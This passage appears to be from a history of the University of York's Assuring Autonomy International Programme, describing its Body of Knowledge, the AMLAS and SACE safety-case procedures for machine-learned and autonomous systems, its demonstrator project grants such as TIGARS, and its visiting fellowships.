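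Khlaaf and Ryan of Adelard, a British safety consultancy, took up that difficulty in a second text on the same entry, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. They drew on TIGARS, a project on autonomous road vehicles that the Programme had helped to fund. They were much more doubtful about mathematical proof than Ashmore's team, who had written that it provides "irrefutable evidence" that a model satisfies its formal properties.

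Most of the research had concerned "pointwise robustness". A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x′* within a distance *d* of *x*. If *x* is a picture of a kneeling worker, a proof of robustness shows that no small change to its pixels will make the model miss the worker. The proof does not cover a picture of another worker taken an hour later. Khlaaf and Ryan pointed out that nobody can list in advance all the pictures the camera will take, and that researchers had chosen the distance *d* arbitrarily. They found it unclear what assurance, if any, such a proof would give.

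They considered a tool called Reluplex more promising because it can also prove other properties of a network. But the engineer first has to write those properties as precise mathematical constraints. That is possible when the network replaces a traditional program whose job is already well specified, but not for a camera that has to recognise people, where the lack of such a specification was a reason to use machine learning.

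The two texts are compatible, because a proof can be indisputable even when the property it proves does little to protect the worker. But the difference between them determines how much an engineer writing a safety case can rely on the proof. Khlaaf and Ryan have the stronger point on perception.

They also showed that older methods can still help. They used a commercial tool that finds bugs without running the code to check YOLO, a widely used program that recognises objects in pictures. The tool found memory leaks, known security weaknesses, and unchecked memory operations that could cause the program to load wrong but plausible numbers into the network. In a demonstration program for live video, two processes could use the same stored image at once, which might corrupt it and lead the network to miss an object. These are ordinary programming errors, unrelated to what the network learned,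 but their effects are harder to predict in a network, where one wrong number may change the output completely or not at all.

#### Deployment

In their general text on 2.3, Ashmore and his co-authors dealt with making a verified model work inside a machine. They assumed that learned models will usually be less reliable than traditional components, so the rest of the system must tolerate an occasional wrong answer. For example, the factory could keep its old laser scanner running alongside the new camera and let either of them slow the arm.

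They recommended four kinds of monitoring, covering the model's inputs, the system's surroundings, the inside of the model and its output. If the factory lights are dimmed, a monitor of the surroundings may detect that conditions no longer match those assumed in training. The developers also need a way to manage updates, which in some applications may come every night.

The machine-learning entry gives developers a good list of things to consider. It is weaker on how to tell when they have done enough, although two of its three parts have "sufficiency" in the title. Under the summary steps, developers "apply appropriate methods" to each activity. Tables list candidate methods, and the survey behind the guidance describes them in more detail, but developers still have to choose among them and defend their choice to a regulator. A year later, York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning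 in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out a step-by-step method for building a safety case for a learned component.

### The first guidance and the gaps

York released the first practical guidance on 8 April 2020, more than two years after the Programme began. Readers could explore 67 areas, each with a definition and a description, but only some had guidance yet. The York team, Programme Fellows and demonstrator projects had written the guidance.

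Many of the gaps were still open in March 2025. *Body of Knowledge*, the index page on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's site, then listed guidance under 27 numbered headings, or 40% of the 67 areas announced in 2020. The share may be higher, because the page links to "some of the guidance", or slightly lower, because one of the 27 headings covers the whole third area and may not be among the 67.

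Implementation accounts for 15 of the 27 headings, required behaviour for six and deviations for four. Approval has two, on identifying the applicable rules and on understanding what they require. That is very little for a programme with regulation as a major focus, and for a reference whose main intended users included regulators. York may have done more for regulators through committees and direct advice, but the website offered them little help with approving a machine.

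Three branches of the Body of Knowledge appear to have one entry for each step of the SUDA model, making 12 entries in total. Two of them, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.2.1.4 Defining acting requirements* and *3.1.3 Identifying deciding deviations*, still listed their practical guidance as "To be determined" after the site passed to the Centre in 2024.

| Step | Defining requirements | Verifying requirements | Identifying deviations |
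|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Guidance listed | Guidance listed | Guidance listed |
| Understand | Guidance listed | Guidance listed | None listed |
| Decide | None listed | Guidance listed | "To be determined" |
| Act | "To be determined" | None listed | None listed |

Sensing has guidance in all three branches, and coverage falls steadily from there to acting, which has none. The gap in acting is probably the least serious, because engineers have tested motors and brakes for generations and existing standards cover them well. The gap in deciding matters more, because McDermid defined an autonomous system as one that makes decisions in place of a human, but the index lists nothing on how to specify those decisions or identify the ways they might go wrong.

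The 14 barriers were covered better. Eight have an obvious counterpart among the headings with guidance, including simulation, monitoring, explanations and the training of AI. The other six are bounding behaviour, cross-domain usage, handover, validation, risk acceptance and accident investigation. Some of these may be covered under other headings, and handover could well appear in the guidance on how people and machines interact. But risk acceptance and accident investigation depend heavily on law and public opinion, so a group of software engineers was less likely to have a ready answer.

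Some headings attracted several texts. The one on interaction between people and machines has eight, explainability has four and the verification of learned models has three. Such unevenness is to be expected in a reference that grew from the bottom up, because people wrote about what they had worked on. York could leave headings blank in the wiki, but with a fixed framework it would have had to fill them or drop them.

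### The funder's mark on the reference

Anyone could read the Body of Knowledge free of charge, which fits the Foundation's charitable object of educating the public. Free access made a practical difference because official standards in the field often cost money. A small company building its first robot could read the same advice as Volvo. The index page asked visitors for some details about themselves so that York could learn what kinds of jobs they did and what kinds of organisations they worked for.

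The reference also covered many industries. The eight texts on people and machines deal with social care, cars, manufacturing, robots that work beside people, healthcare and aviation. None is about ships, although shipping is the main business of the Foundation's company. This would be surprising if the company had steered the work towards its own customers.

York labelled its main guidance on machine learning "cross-domain", meaning that it applies in any industry. A hospital and a car factory both need training data that match the place where the machine will work, so it makes sense to explain this once. But the acceptable number of missed detections depends on what happens after a miss, which differs between a hospital pharmacy and a motorway, so a text for every industry can hardly give a figure. The machine-learning entry therefore lacks firm criteria partly because of the wide scope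 that made the reference useful to so many people.

Projects funded by the Foundation supplied much of the content. Several texts on the index carry a project's name, such as SAM in healthcare or Safe-SCAD in cars. Bloomfield and Khlaaf (2020), for example, acknowledged the Programme's partial support in the introduction to the TIGARS project's technical notes, and Khlaaf and Ryan condensed some of that material into their entry on verification. York published their doubts about mathematical proof next to the more confident text that its own staff had helped to write.

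Ashmore, the first author named on the Body of Knowledge's core machine-learning texts, worked for the Ministry of Defence's research agency. He and his York colleagues published the texts on a site that a civilian charity was funding.

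## The move from a reference work to step-by-step guidance

### Why York wrote procedures

The Body of Knowledge's entry on machine learning left engineers to decide what to do first, what to write down and how their results would add up to a safety case. York's next two publications addressed this with procedures that a team can follow from beginning to end. AMLAS, published on 4 February 2021, covers a single machine-learned component, while SACE, dated July 2022, covers the whole autonomous system.

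According to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), nobody can assure the safety of a system that uses machine learning without explicitly and systematically establishing confidence in the learned part. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of AMLAS, reports that other researchers had proposed layouts for safety cases but had not explained how to connect them with the work of developing a model. York was well placed to explain this because Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson had already surveyed the methods for each step of that work. On most other subjects in the Body of Knowledge, York had too little material for a complete procedure.

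York first meant the two formats to work together, and AMLAS refers readers to the Body of Knowledge for further guidance at five of its six stages. York then gave the procedures more prominence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's news archive records the launch of a separate guidance website on 21 February 2022. The University of York described it as the home of its expert guidance, including an interactive version of AMLAS. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's main site still offered the Body of Knowledge, but the Programme's *Guidance* page listed it after SACE and AMLAS. Since the Programme ended, the University of York has kept the Body of Knowledge in an archive of "legacy work" with the demonstrator projects.

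### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before the machine enters service. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages and 17 activities, which run alongside the model's development. Each document the team uses or produces has a letter code, from A to HH. Borg and colleagues, who applied the method to an emergency braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), count 34 of these documents. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a ready-made piece of safety case with blanks for the system's details. A team that fails at one stage goes back to an earlier one.

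Hawkins and colleagues illustrate several of the stages with a driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A camera feeds pictures to a learned object detector, which draws a box around each person it finds. The figures come from an earlier study by Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch and several members of the York team.

In the first stage, scoping, the team uses the safety requirements for the whole car and descriptions of the car, its surroundings and the detector's job to work out what the detector has to contribute. In the example, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. This requirement does not depend on machine learning. A second sensor or an attentive driver might justify a weaker requirement, but the team has to allow for people's tendency to trust machines too much.

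Engineers can't test a neural network against the words "correct position". In the second stage they translate the requirement into things they can measure:

- each box may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian;
- the detector must find the position of the relevant feature to within 5 pixels in each frame;
- it must identify the presence of anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93;
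- it must perform as required throughout the expected range of lighting, and identify people whatever their pose.

Domain experts then review the list, or engineers simulate a car that obeys it and watch what happens.

The weak point is the step from the first stage to the second. Hawkins and colleagues offer 0.93 as an illustration and do not derive it. It allows seven wrong answers in every hundred, and whether that is tolerable depends on which answers are wrong. Paterson and colleagues went further in 2025 with a detector for stop signs. They started from the number of signs a careful human driver misses per 1,000 miles, and considered how many signs the car would meet and how many frames it would have of each. They then required the detector to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but did not show how they calculated that figure. They also listed how to define precise safety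 metrics as one of the method's open questions.

In the third stage the team writes data requirements under the four headings used in the Body of Knowledge: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevance means, for instance, that the training pictures should be taken from a position like that of the car's camera, which rules out aerial views. Accuracy requires a rule for labelling. If the detector must locate people to within 50 centimetres, the labellers need to know which part of a person to measure from, and one suggested rule is the part nearest the road.

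Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues consider a detector for 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. They accept that most teams will not cover everything, but they require the team to find the gaps and explain why these do not make the system unsafe. Some gaps are unavoidable, because it would be too dangerous to film small children running in front of fast cars.

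This stage produces three sets of data. The developers train the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second. They don't see the third, which is used for verification. The people who collect this third set look for realistic situations that could make the model fail, such as an icy road in fog with a car approaching on the wrong side.

Model learning, the fourth stage, produces the model, the results of the developers' own tests and a log of their decisions. The log records why they chose that type of model, how they set its thresholds and which software they used. If the tests show more errors in bright sunlight, the developers may go back and collect more sunlit pictures. If several candidate models pass, each better at a different task, the developers have to justify their choice.

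In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers verify the model using the hidden data. Every safety requirement needs at least one test or mathematical proof. The more harm a failure could do, the more separate the two teams should be. AMLAS is closer to Khlaaf and Ryan's doubts about proof than to York's earlier text in the Body of Knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof of robustness to pixel changes below 0.06 gives a user little information about how the model will perform in rain. They prefer measures that relate to real road conditions, such as how much blur from dirt on the lens the model can tolerate.

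The last stage is deployment. The team predicts the errors the model will make, records them in a log, designs the rest of the car to tolerate them and tests the result in realistic scenarios. A pedestrian who passes behind an obstacle is still there, so the car can ignore a disappearance that lasts only a few frames. It can also decide by majority over a series of frames. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a required accuracy of 80%, which the model cannot reach in every frame. If the model were right 80% of the time and its errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because successive frames show the same person in the same shadow, and a model that misses her once will probably miss her again.

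In another example, the car monitors the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark for the detector. Lane's team had warned about this fallback in 2016, although dusk comes on gradually.

### How the pieces form an argument

The completed patterns join into one safety case for the component. Its top claim is that the detector, in its defined surroundings, satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. Two branches support this claim, one about how the model was developed and the other about how it is deployed. On the development branch, the team argues first that the measurable requirements capture what the car needs, and then that the model meets each of them, with the verification results as evidence that it does.

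Poor training data would be a reason to distrust a detector's test results, although good data do not prove that the detector is safe. In the patterns, the arguments about data and training therefore sit beside the main argument, attached at marked points where a sceptic might want more reason for confidence. A regulator who doubts the figure of 0.93 can follow the claim down to the test results and then sideways to the pictures behind them.

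The first pattern also includes the assumption that somebody has identified the right safety requirements for the car. AMLAS does not test this, so the team could complete all 34 documents and still have a dangerous car because nobody had thought about cyclists.

### SACE and the whole system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) followed 17 months after AMLAS and set out a method for finding those requirements. The method has eight stages and 31 activities. A team using the method first describes what the machine will do on its own, where it will do it and which situations it will meet. They search those situations for hazards, including any that arise from the machine's own decisions. They then write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the machine must behave to stay safe, for example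 when a sudden rainstorm hits a driverless car.

In the next stages, a team using SACE turns this concept into safety requirements, divides them among the parts of the machine as the design becomes more detailed, and looks for failures that could prevent the machine from meeting them. The team uses AMLAS for any part that relies on machine learning. For the pedestrian crossing, the team would work out that the car must detect people on the crossing from 50 metres away and would assign that requirement to the detector. It would use other methods for the brakes. In the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's launch announcement, Hawkins said that SACE "sits above" AMLAS and that the safety case for the learned component fits into the one for the system.

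York also developed two methods to bridge the gap between them, which McDermid and colleagues describe. In the first, engineers look for errors in the machine's picture of the world that could lead to a hazardous decision. In the second, they look for decisions that would be wrong even if that picture were perfect. The index of the Body of Knowledge had listed nothing on the subject of the second method.

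SACE's seventh stage covers what happens when the machine leaves the conditions its designers planned for. The team has to show that the machine can detect the limits of those conditions, cross them safely in both directions and has a strategy for minimising risk while outside them. McDermid and colleagues note that handing control to a person may be impracticable or unethical at that point. SACE handles the example of the car at dusk better than AMLAS does.

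SACE covers only the work done before a machine enters service, deals with one machine at a time and leaves law and ethics to separate guidance. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, although Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing on one can be extremely difficult. This leaves risk acceptance, which had been one of York's 14 critical barriers, unresolved.

### What a procedure gives and what it leaves out

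With a procedure, a team can see how much work remains. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes a prototype add-on for the drawing program Microsoft Visio, released in May 2022, that takes users through the AMLAS activities, tracks their progress and builds the safety case as they add documents. Such a tool would be hard to build for a wiki, which has no fixed order or end point. Assessors can also ask any company that uses AMLAS for the same document and know what it should contain.

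The convenience carries a risk because software can detect when a box in a diagram is empty, but not when the reasoning in it is poor. The Nimrod case showed that a safety case can look finished and still be worthless. AMLAS also repeatedly requires the team to justify that something is sufficient without defining what would be sufficient. The Body of Knowledge had the same weakness, but a team using AMLAS at least has to put its answer in writing, where someone can challenge it.

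York's step-by-step guidance covers less than the Body of Knowledge did. AMLAS expands only the entry on machine learning and its three parts, a small portion of a reference that covered 67 areas. SACE covers much of the material on required behaviour and deviations from it. Neither has a stage on gaining approval to operate, the fourth area of the Body of Knowledge and already its thinnest. SACE lists safety assessors among its readers and is meant to help them decide what to review, but neither document explains which regulator a small company should approach, or under which law.

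Outsiders were also no longer authors. The two documents have ten authors between them, all from York, whereas Programme Fellows and project teams had written parts of the Body of Knowledge under their own names. Ten people from outside the university, including staff of Bosch, Dstl and NHS Digital, reviewed the draft of AMLAS, but the authors decided what to change. A procedure also has less room than a wiki for disagreements such as Khlaaf and Ryan's, because a team needs one instruction at a time.

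### Drift, and the 2025 revision

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 survey, notes that AMLAS covers models trained offline. AMLAS requires teams to set safety requirements for performance and robustness, but they may add other kinds, such as a requirement that doctors can interpret the output. The survey slightly overstates this by saying that AMLAS always bases safety requirements on performance and robustness.

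The first limit matters more in practice, and people applying the method to medicine encountered it. NHS Digital, which ran technology for England's health service, addressed it in *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. Patients and diseases change, so a model may perform worse than it did in testing even if nobody alters it. NHS Digital told manufacturers to add a safety requirement for this "data drift" and to agree with the hospital who would monitor it. One of NHS Digital's staff had reviewed the AMLAS draft, and the organisation had organised conferences with the Programme, so it was not a detached critic.

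The 2021 text called for monitoring but left much of the argument about safety in operation to other guidance. Paterson and colleagues rebuilt the deployment stage in 2025. A team following the guidance now logs its assumptions, including the kinds of input it expects, checks that the final hardware and software match those assumptions, and plans monitoring for the life of the system. Online monitoring checks whether the model still meets its requirements, and offline monitoring checks whether those requirements are still the right ones. After one system for diagnosing prostate cancer was deployed, people found that the model could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard nobody had identified during design.

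This is a substantial but incomplete answer to the problem of drift, whether or not the NHS text prompted it. Paterson and colleagues still consider monitoring through life an open question, and they say that AMLAS needs further work before it suits other kinds of learning. One team had already applied it to a reinforcement learning system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, and found the first two stages a significant challenge.

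### Free to copy, not to change

AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, and SACE are both free. SACE and York's own copy of AMLAS carry the Creative Commons Attribution-NoDerivatives 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and share the text, even commercially, as long as they credit York. People may also alter the text for their own use, but anyone who wants to distribute an altered version has to ask the authors.

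A carmaker can therefore rewrite AMLAS as an internal handbook, but a regulator needs permission to publish a translation or a shortened edition for hospitals. The licence protects York's wording and diagrams but not the ideas, so a standards committee may describe the same six stages in its own words, though that takes longer and may introduce mistakes. The restriction is awkward because a charity funded the work for use in many industries, and each needs its own examples.

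York may have wanted to stop anyone from deleting the verification stage and leaving the university's name on the cover. Less restrictive terms can address that. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association for safety engineers, lets people adapt its guidance on autonomous systems for any purpose if they credit the source and indicate whether they changed anything.

NHS Digital adapted AMLAS without altering it by writing a companion text that reproduces none of York's content and refers readers to AMLAS's numbered stages and claims. Manufacturers therefore need to consult both documents, and the references depend on York's numbering. NHS Digital discusses routine monitoring under claim G6.3 and changes to the model under G6.8, but in the 2025 version of AMLAS, G6.3 concerns integration testing and G6.8 no longer exists.

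The 2025 article offers another way round the restriction, because it contains all six stages of AMLAS with their argument patterns, and its licence allows anyone to adapt the text, even commercially. A hospital regulator could now publish its own edition of AMLAS based on the article instead of the guidance. SACE has no equivalent article. The overview of SACE by McDermid and colleagues has an equally open licence, but it summarises the eight stages and gives the full argument pattern for only the first.

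## Project grants to teams outside York

York wrote AMLAS and SACE itself but spent much of the grant on demonstrator projects, in which teams elsewhere worked with real or prototype machines. The university counts 26 of these projects in six years.

### The terms of an award

York had chosen its first five projects by September 2018, when a second call for proposals had just closed. The University of York's *Up to £500,000 awards available for demonstrator projects* (2018) sets out the terms of that call. Up to ten teams could win up to £500,000 each, and companies, universities or groups of organisations could apply from anywhere in the world. The minimum award was £100,000, according to the University of York's *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme* (2018). Applicants had about nine weeks and had to meet six conditions:

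- address a critical barrier to assurance and regulation;
- propose new work that someone could evaluate during the project and afterwards;
- build on existing work to produce a system, or part of one, for use in trials;
- include possible ways of assuring or regulating the technology;
- produce results relevant to other industries and technologies;
- involve regulators.

The third condition made the grants go further. A working robot can cost more than the whole award, so York paid for the safety work and applicants supplied most of the technology. The fifth condition made it harder for a company to use a charity's grant to get free consultancy on its own product. York also planned to publish the results in the Body of Knowledge, where competitors could read them. The conditions did not mention the people who would work with the machine.

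### The sums

The first five projects were worth £2.2 million, or about £440,000 each. The next five shared just over £1.2 million, or about £240,000 each, according to the University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019). York announced them nearly ten months after the second call closed, so they were probably its winners. York had allowed for ten awards of up to £500,000 each in that call, a total of £5 million, or half of the Foundation's grant. It appears to have made only five, at about half the maximum size on average.

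*Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, values the 26 projects together at "over £5.5mil of investment". The third row of the table is that total minus the amounts for the first two groups.

| Projects | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in 2018 | 5 | £2.2 million | £440,000 |
| Announced in July 2019 | 5 | £1.2 million | £240,000 |
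| All others | 16 | £2.1 million | £130,000 |
| **Total** | **26** | **£5.5 million** | **£210,000** |

In July 2019 York put its investment so far at almost £3 million, but the first two rows of the table add up to £3.4 million. If York's running total is right, the first five projects cost about £350,000 each and the last 16 about £160,000 each. Perhaps the £2.2 million included money from partners, or York reduced the awards when it finalised the contracts.

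The same doubt applies to the overall total of £5.5 million, because the Foundation does not say whose investment it is counting. The projects received 55% of the Foundation's £10 million grant if all the money came from it, and a smaller share if the total includes partners' money. Some of the money may also have gone to York, which was a partner in two of the five projects announced in 2019, one on factory robots and one on handing control of a car back to its driver.

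The awards shrank on either measure. At British university rates, £440,000 pays for a small team for a year or two, and £130,000 for roughly one researcher for a year. The smaller sum may be enough to try a method on one machine, but not to monitor that machine in service for several years and see whether the safety case still holds. York asked for work that someone could evaluate after the project ended, but the grant would have run out by then.

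### Who got in

Kelly named a leader or a site for each of the first five projects. Volvo Construction Equipment in Sweden was the industrial lead for a project on construction machines that work together. Machining Centres Europe, in Italy, led one on robots in flexible manufacturing. A project on autonomous medication management was based in the intensive care unit of a Derby hospital. Bristol Robotics led work on assistive robots in healthcare, and Adelard led work on road vehicles that involved vehicles in Japan.

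These partners had things York could not have produced on its own. For example, a computer scientist can model how nurses give drugs, but needs access to an intensive care unit to see what they do on a busy night.

The 2019 group looks different because York named only universities as partners. Oxford studied how a vehicle can explain its decisions. The Australian National University worked towards a safety rating for autonomous systems, like those car buyers already use. Sheffield and York worked on robots that share a workspace with people, and Virginia, Carnegie Mellon and York studied handover in cars. Hertfordshire ran a small feasibility study of whether a robot's social credibility is linked to how well it performs safety-related behaviour. Although the call was for systems ready for trials, most of the applicants, or at least most of the winners, were academics. Companies may have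 taken part without being named.

Some later projects involved public services and working sites, including the Welsh Ambulance Service and Boulby Mine. The University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* lists 11 of the 26 projects under health and social care, four under cars and three under shipping. The other eight cover manufacturing, aviation, mining, space, farming and quarrying. Shipping's share is modest, given that it is the industry the Foundation's company mainly serves.

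York named no regulator as a leader or partner in the first ten projects. Project teams consulted regulators instead, which gave regulators less control than holding the grant would have. This may be better, because a regulator that helps build a product's safety case may later have to judge it.

### TIGARS: a driverless vehicle and a model car

Adelard's project received one of the larger awards. The University of York's *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS (TIGARS)* describes a plan to first address the assurance of driverless vehicles that companies were already deploying, and then study how existing methods had to change for current and future vehicles. Adelard worked with the Japanese company Witz Corporation, the universities of Nagoya and Kanagawa, and City, University of London.

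The partners began with a joint workshop to look for gaps in the assurance of an experimental vehicle. They then set up test facilities and ran trials with a vehicle of their own. They also experimented on a Donkey car, a radio-controlled model that hobbyists fit with a camera and a small computer so that it can steer itself. A model car is cheap to crash and runs the same general kind of software as a large one. The team's findings about faults in that software should apply to real cars better than any findings about traffic.

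Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, reported the results in February 2020, about a year and a half after York was finalising the contracts. According to Adelard's *TIGARS*, they take the form of short topic notes of 7 to 12 pages, each on an area where assurance was difficult. There are eight subjects:

- **Assurance in general:** how to argue that a vehicle deserves trust.
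- **Resilience and safety requirements:** what the vehicle must do when something goes wrong.
- **Open systems:** how to assure a vehicle whose parts, owners and surroundings keep changing.
- **Formal verification and static analysis:** what engineers can establish about learned software by proof, or by inspecting the code without running it.
- **Simulation and dynamic testing:** what they can learn by running it.
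- **Defence in depth and diversity:** how to add protective layers that do not all fail for the same reason. A second camera model trained on the same pictures as the first may miss the same pedestrian.
- **Security-informed safety:** how to allow for an attacker as well as an accident.
- **Standards and guidelines:** how to read the existing rules until better ones arrive.

The team also said that an assurance case for such a vehicle should at least describe the system and its environment, establish how much trust is needed in that environment, and show whether the vehicle is trustworthy enough to deploy. It should also cover whether the vehicle will stay trustworthy when the environment changes.

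The project recommended building such cases with Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a notation that competes with York's Goal Structuring Notation. This suggests that York, which paid for the project, did not dictate the results. But Adelard had developed Claims, Arguments and Evidence, so its team was always likely to recommend it.

The clearest contribution to the Body of Knowledge is the text in which Khlaaf and Ryan questioned how much a mathematical proof establishes about a camera. It covers one of the eight subjects. Adelard's website links to all the notes, but only an engineer who knows that the project existed will know to read about the other seven there.

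TIGARS also had links to international standards. York's page lists four papers, two in Japanese on the standardisation of "open systems dependability". One of these appeared in January 2019, only months after York was finalising the contracts, so the work behind it probably began before the grant.

Adelard names the UK Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government body that advised on protection against attack, as a joint funder of this work. That body may have contributed as much to the material on security as the Foundation did.

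### From one machine to general advice

The team behind MeSAPro, a project on robots for soft-fruit farms, defined safety requirements for the robot's sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and formally verified those for the first three. The Body of Knowledge lists guidance on verifying requirements for only those three, and MeSAPro may be one reason. But it lists no guidance on defining requirements for deciding or acting, although the team had written requirements for both.

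Perhaps those requirements were too specific to fruit. Turning a finding about one robot into advice for every industry is a separate job, and a small team has little reason to do it once its grant has ended. A shipping project called BOAUT studied how an autonomous vessel can stay within safe limits when it leaves its planned path. The project addressed "bounding behaviour", a critical barrier that never got an obvious heading in the Body of Knowledge.

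Transfer worked better once York had a procedure for partners to try. SAFR, a healthcare project, asked manufacturers questions based on the stages of AMLAS and used their answers to develop guidance for developers and regulators. NHS Digital's companion to AMLAS appears to be the result. The sepsis team that struggled with the first two stages of AMLAS also seems to have been running a demonstrator project. In both cases, people who knew medicine tested York's general method and found where it needed more detail.

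### Borrowed systems

York relied on its partners for machines, so it could study only those that a partner already had and was willing to share. In September 2018 the Programme was involved in a feasibility study of an autonomous combine harvester and tractor with Harper Adams, an agricultural university. Kelly hoped the study would lead to a full-scale demonstrator. The only farming project on the final list is the one on soft fruit.

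Some teams had good access to real systems or sites. The ASSIST project adapted the company Corti's AI platform, which ambulance services had already piloted in Copenhagen, for use in Wales. Another project tested mine-inspection drones in a York laboratory, then at Boulby Mine.

Other projects had no machine to test. A team in air traffic control used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. This lets researchers learn how controllers would react before anyone builds the software, but it can't show how the finished software would fail. Swansea University studied the law on ships controlled from the shore, including the position of the seafarers on board and in the control centre. Both subjects were worth studying, but "demonstrator" is a loose description of these projects.

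### Two reviews of the projects

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy published its own review of all 26 projects. The Centre's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* calls the review a "compilation" with links to each project's page. Lloyd's Register Foundation says the review showcases the projects' "breadth, impact, and legacies" and that the examples have been "instrumental" in helping organisations make decisions based on evidence, but its summary doesn't name any of those organisations. The review is useful for finding a project, but its compilers belonged to the organisation that had run the scheme and had little reason to dwell on disappointments.

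Preston, Sujan and Habli were more critical in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (2025). They examined 22 of the projects to see which had taken a "human-centred" approach, meaning that the team had studied the whole work system, including the people, their tasks, their tools and their organisation. At the factory bench, that would include the production targets that tempt a worker to reach in before the arm has slowed down. The three researchers then judged with hindsight where such an approach would have helped.

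They found that only ASSIST had used a method for understanding that wider system. Its researchers observed and interviewed people in the ambulance service, then organised their findings using a patient safety model with six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment. They used the results to recommend how the service should use the AI.

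Other teams had done some human-centred work, and consulting stakeholders was one of the most common activities. A marine project held a panel discussion on adopting AI at sea, and a project on robots for assisted living surveyed medical staff, carers and possible users. The quarrying and factory-robot projects, along with TIGARS, used a hazard analysis method that covers accidents caused by interactions between parts of a system, even when no part has broken. Preston and colleagues thought that TIGARS could still have understood the vehicle's environment more fully by analysing the work system. They also noted that the fruit-robot team had rated the severity of its hazards without making clear whether it had considered the full system, so it may have missed some hazards.

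The team working on handover in cars used the term "human-centred" for a neural network that predicts how a driver will take back control. The team had involved users in its evaluation, but Preston and colleagues did not think this was enough to justify the term.

This pattern is close to what the 2018 call asked for. Applicants had to involve regulators, which helps explain why many teams consulted outsiders. Nobody told them to study the daily work of the people who would use the machine, and few would have done so unprompted on a small grant.

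The analysis has weaknesses. All three reviewers worked at York, and Habli had been on the Programme's team since at least 2018. They also planned to develop a human-centred framework for assurance, which gave them an interest in finding a need for one. They did not publish a scoring scheme, and with hindsight almost any project "could have benefitted" from a wider view. But they named particular projects and said what each lacked, so their criticism is easy to check.

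Their count of one may be too low. In the description they reproduce, the medication project in Derby "focused on the clinical system rather than the technology itself", which sounds much like the approach they were looking for. York's full list also has four health and social care projects that they left out, including two called "Human factors in AI" and "Human-Centred Explainability". Even if all five had studied the wider work system, most of the 26 would still have concentrated on the machine.

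## The visiting fellowships

York also brought in outside experts to work alongside its own researchers. The first of these Programme Fellows joined in the second half of 2018, and in April 2019 York opened the scheme to applicants from industry, universities and regulators. There were 17 fellows by 2022, and the final list has 19.

### A month in York, expenses paid

Fellows received reasonable travel, accommodation and subsistence costs for a one-month residency, according to the University of York's *Programme Fellows*. The terms list no salary, so employers presumably kept paying their staff. Demonstrator projects could win up to £500,000 each. If each fellow's visit cost £5,000, which is only a guess, all 19 would have cost £95,000 in total, less than the smallest project award on offer in 2018. Mario Gleirscher, who works on robot controllers, cost the Programme even less because the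 German Research Foundation funded his fellowship.

In return, the University of York's 2019 call, *Contribute to the safe introduction and adoption of RAS*, asked fellows to contribute in at least one of seven areas, but set no minimum amount of work. Fellows could, for example, define critical barriers, write parts of the Body of Knowledge, work on certifying systems that use AI, write joint papers, or help build a community.

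Simon Burton, who became a fellow while at Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, said York had "turned the usual model on its head" because he would normally pay a university to work for him. The sums were small, so the more important difference was probably who chose the subject. A company that commissions research picks the question and may keep the results private, whereas fellows worked on problems York had already decided to study, and several published their results.

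The final version of the University of York's *Programme Fellows* lists 19 people, eight of whom held university posts. Five worked for BMW, Bosch, the self-driving car developer Argo AI, and the technology firms Kyndryl and CACI. Two came from Dstl. The other four were a hospital doctor, an independent consultant, a safety consultant who also taught at Warwick Medical School, and Burton, who had moved to the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

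York says that fellows also came from regulatory bodies, but the list shows nobody employed by one. The list omits earlier jobs, including Burton's at Bosch, so someone on it may have worked for a regulator at the time. Even so, few fellows came from regulators, and few of the named partners in the first ten projects were regulators.

### Rob Ashmore and the machine-learning survey

Ashmore wanted to make the Programme's work more accessible to his laboratory, Dstl. The most substantial product of his fellowship is *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, the May 2019 survey behind the Body of Knowledge's entry on machine learning. Ashmore and colleagues presented it as the first survey of methods for producing evidence that a learned component is safe enough for its intended use. Most earlier surveys covered only one type of model or one step in building a model.

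For each of four stages, the survey sets out the properties developers should aim for, the methods that help and the problems still unsolved. It lists 14 properties and 35 unsolved problems in total. A survey on this scale probably took more than a month, so the residency may have been only part of the collaboration.

| Stage | Desired properties | Unsolved problems | Example of a problem |
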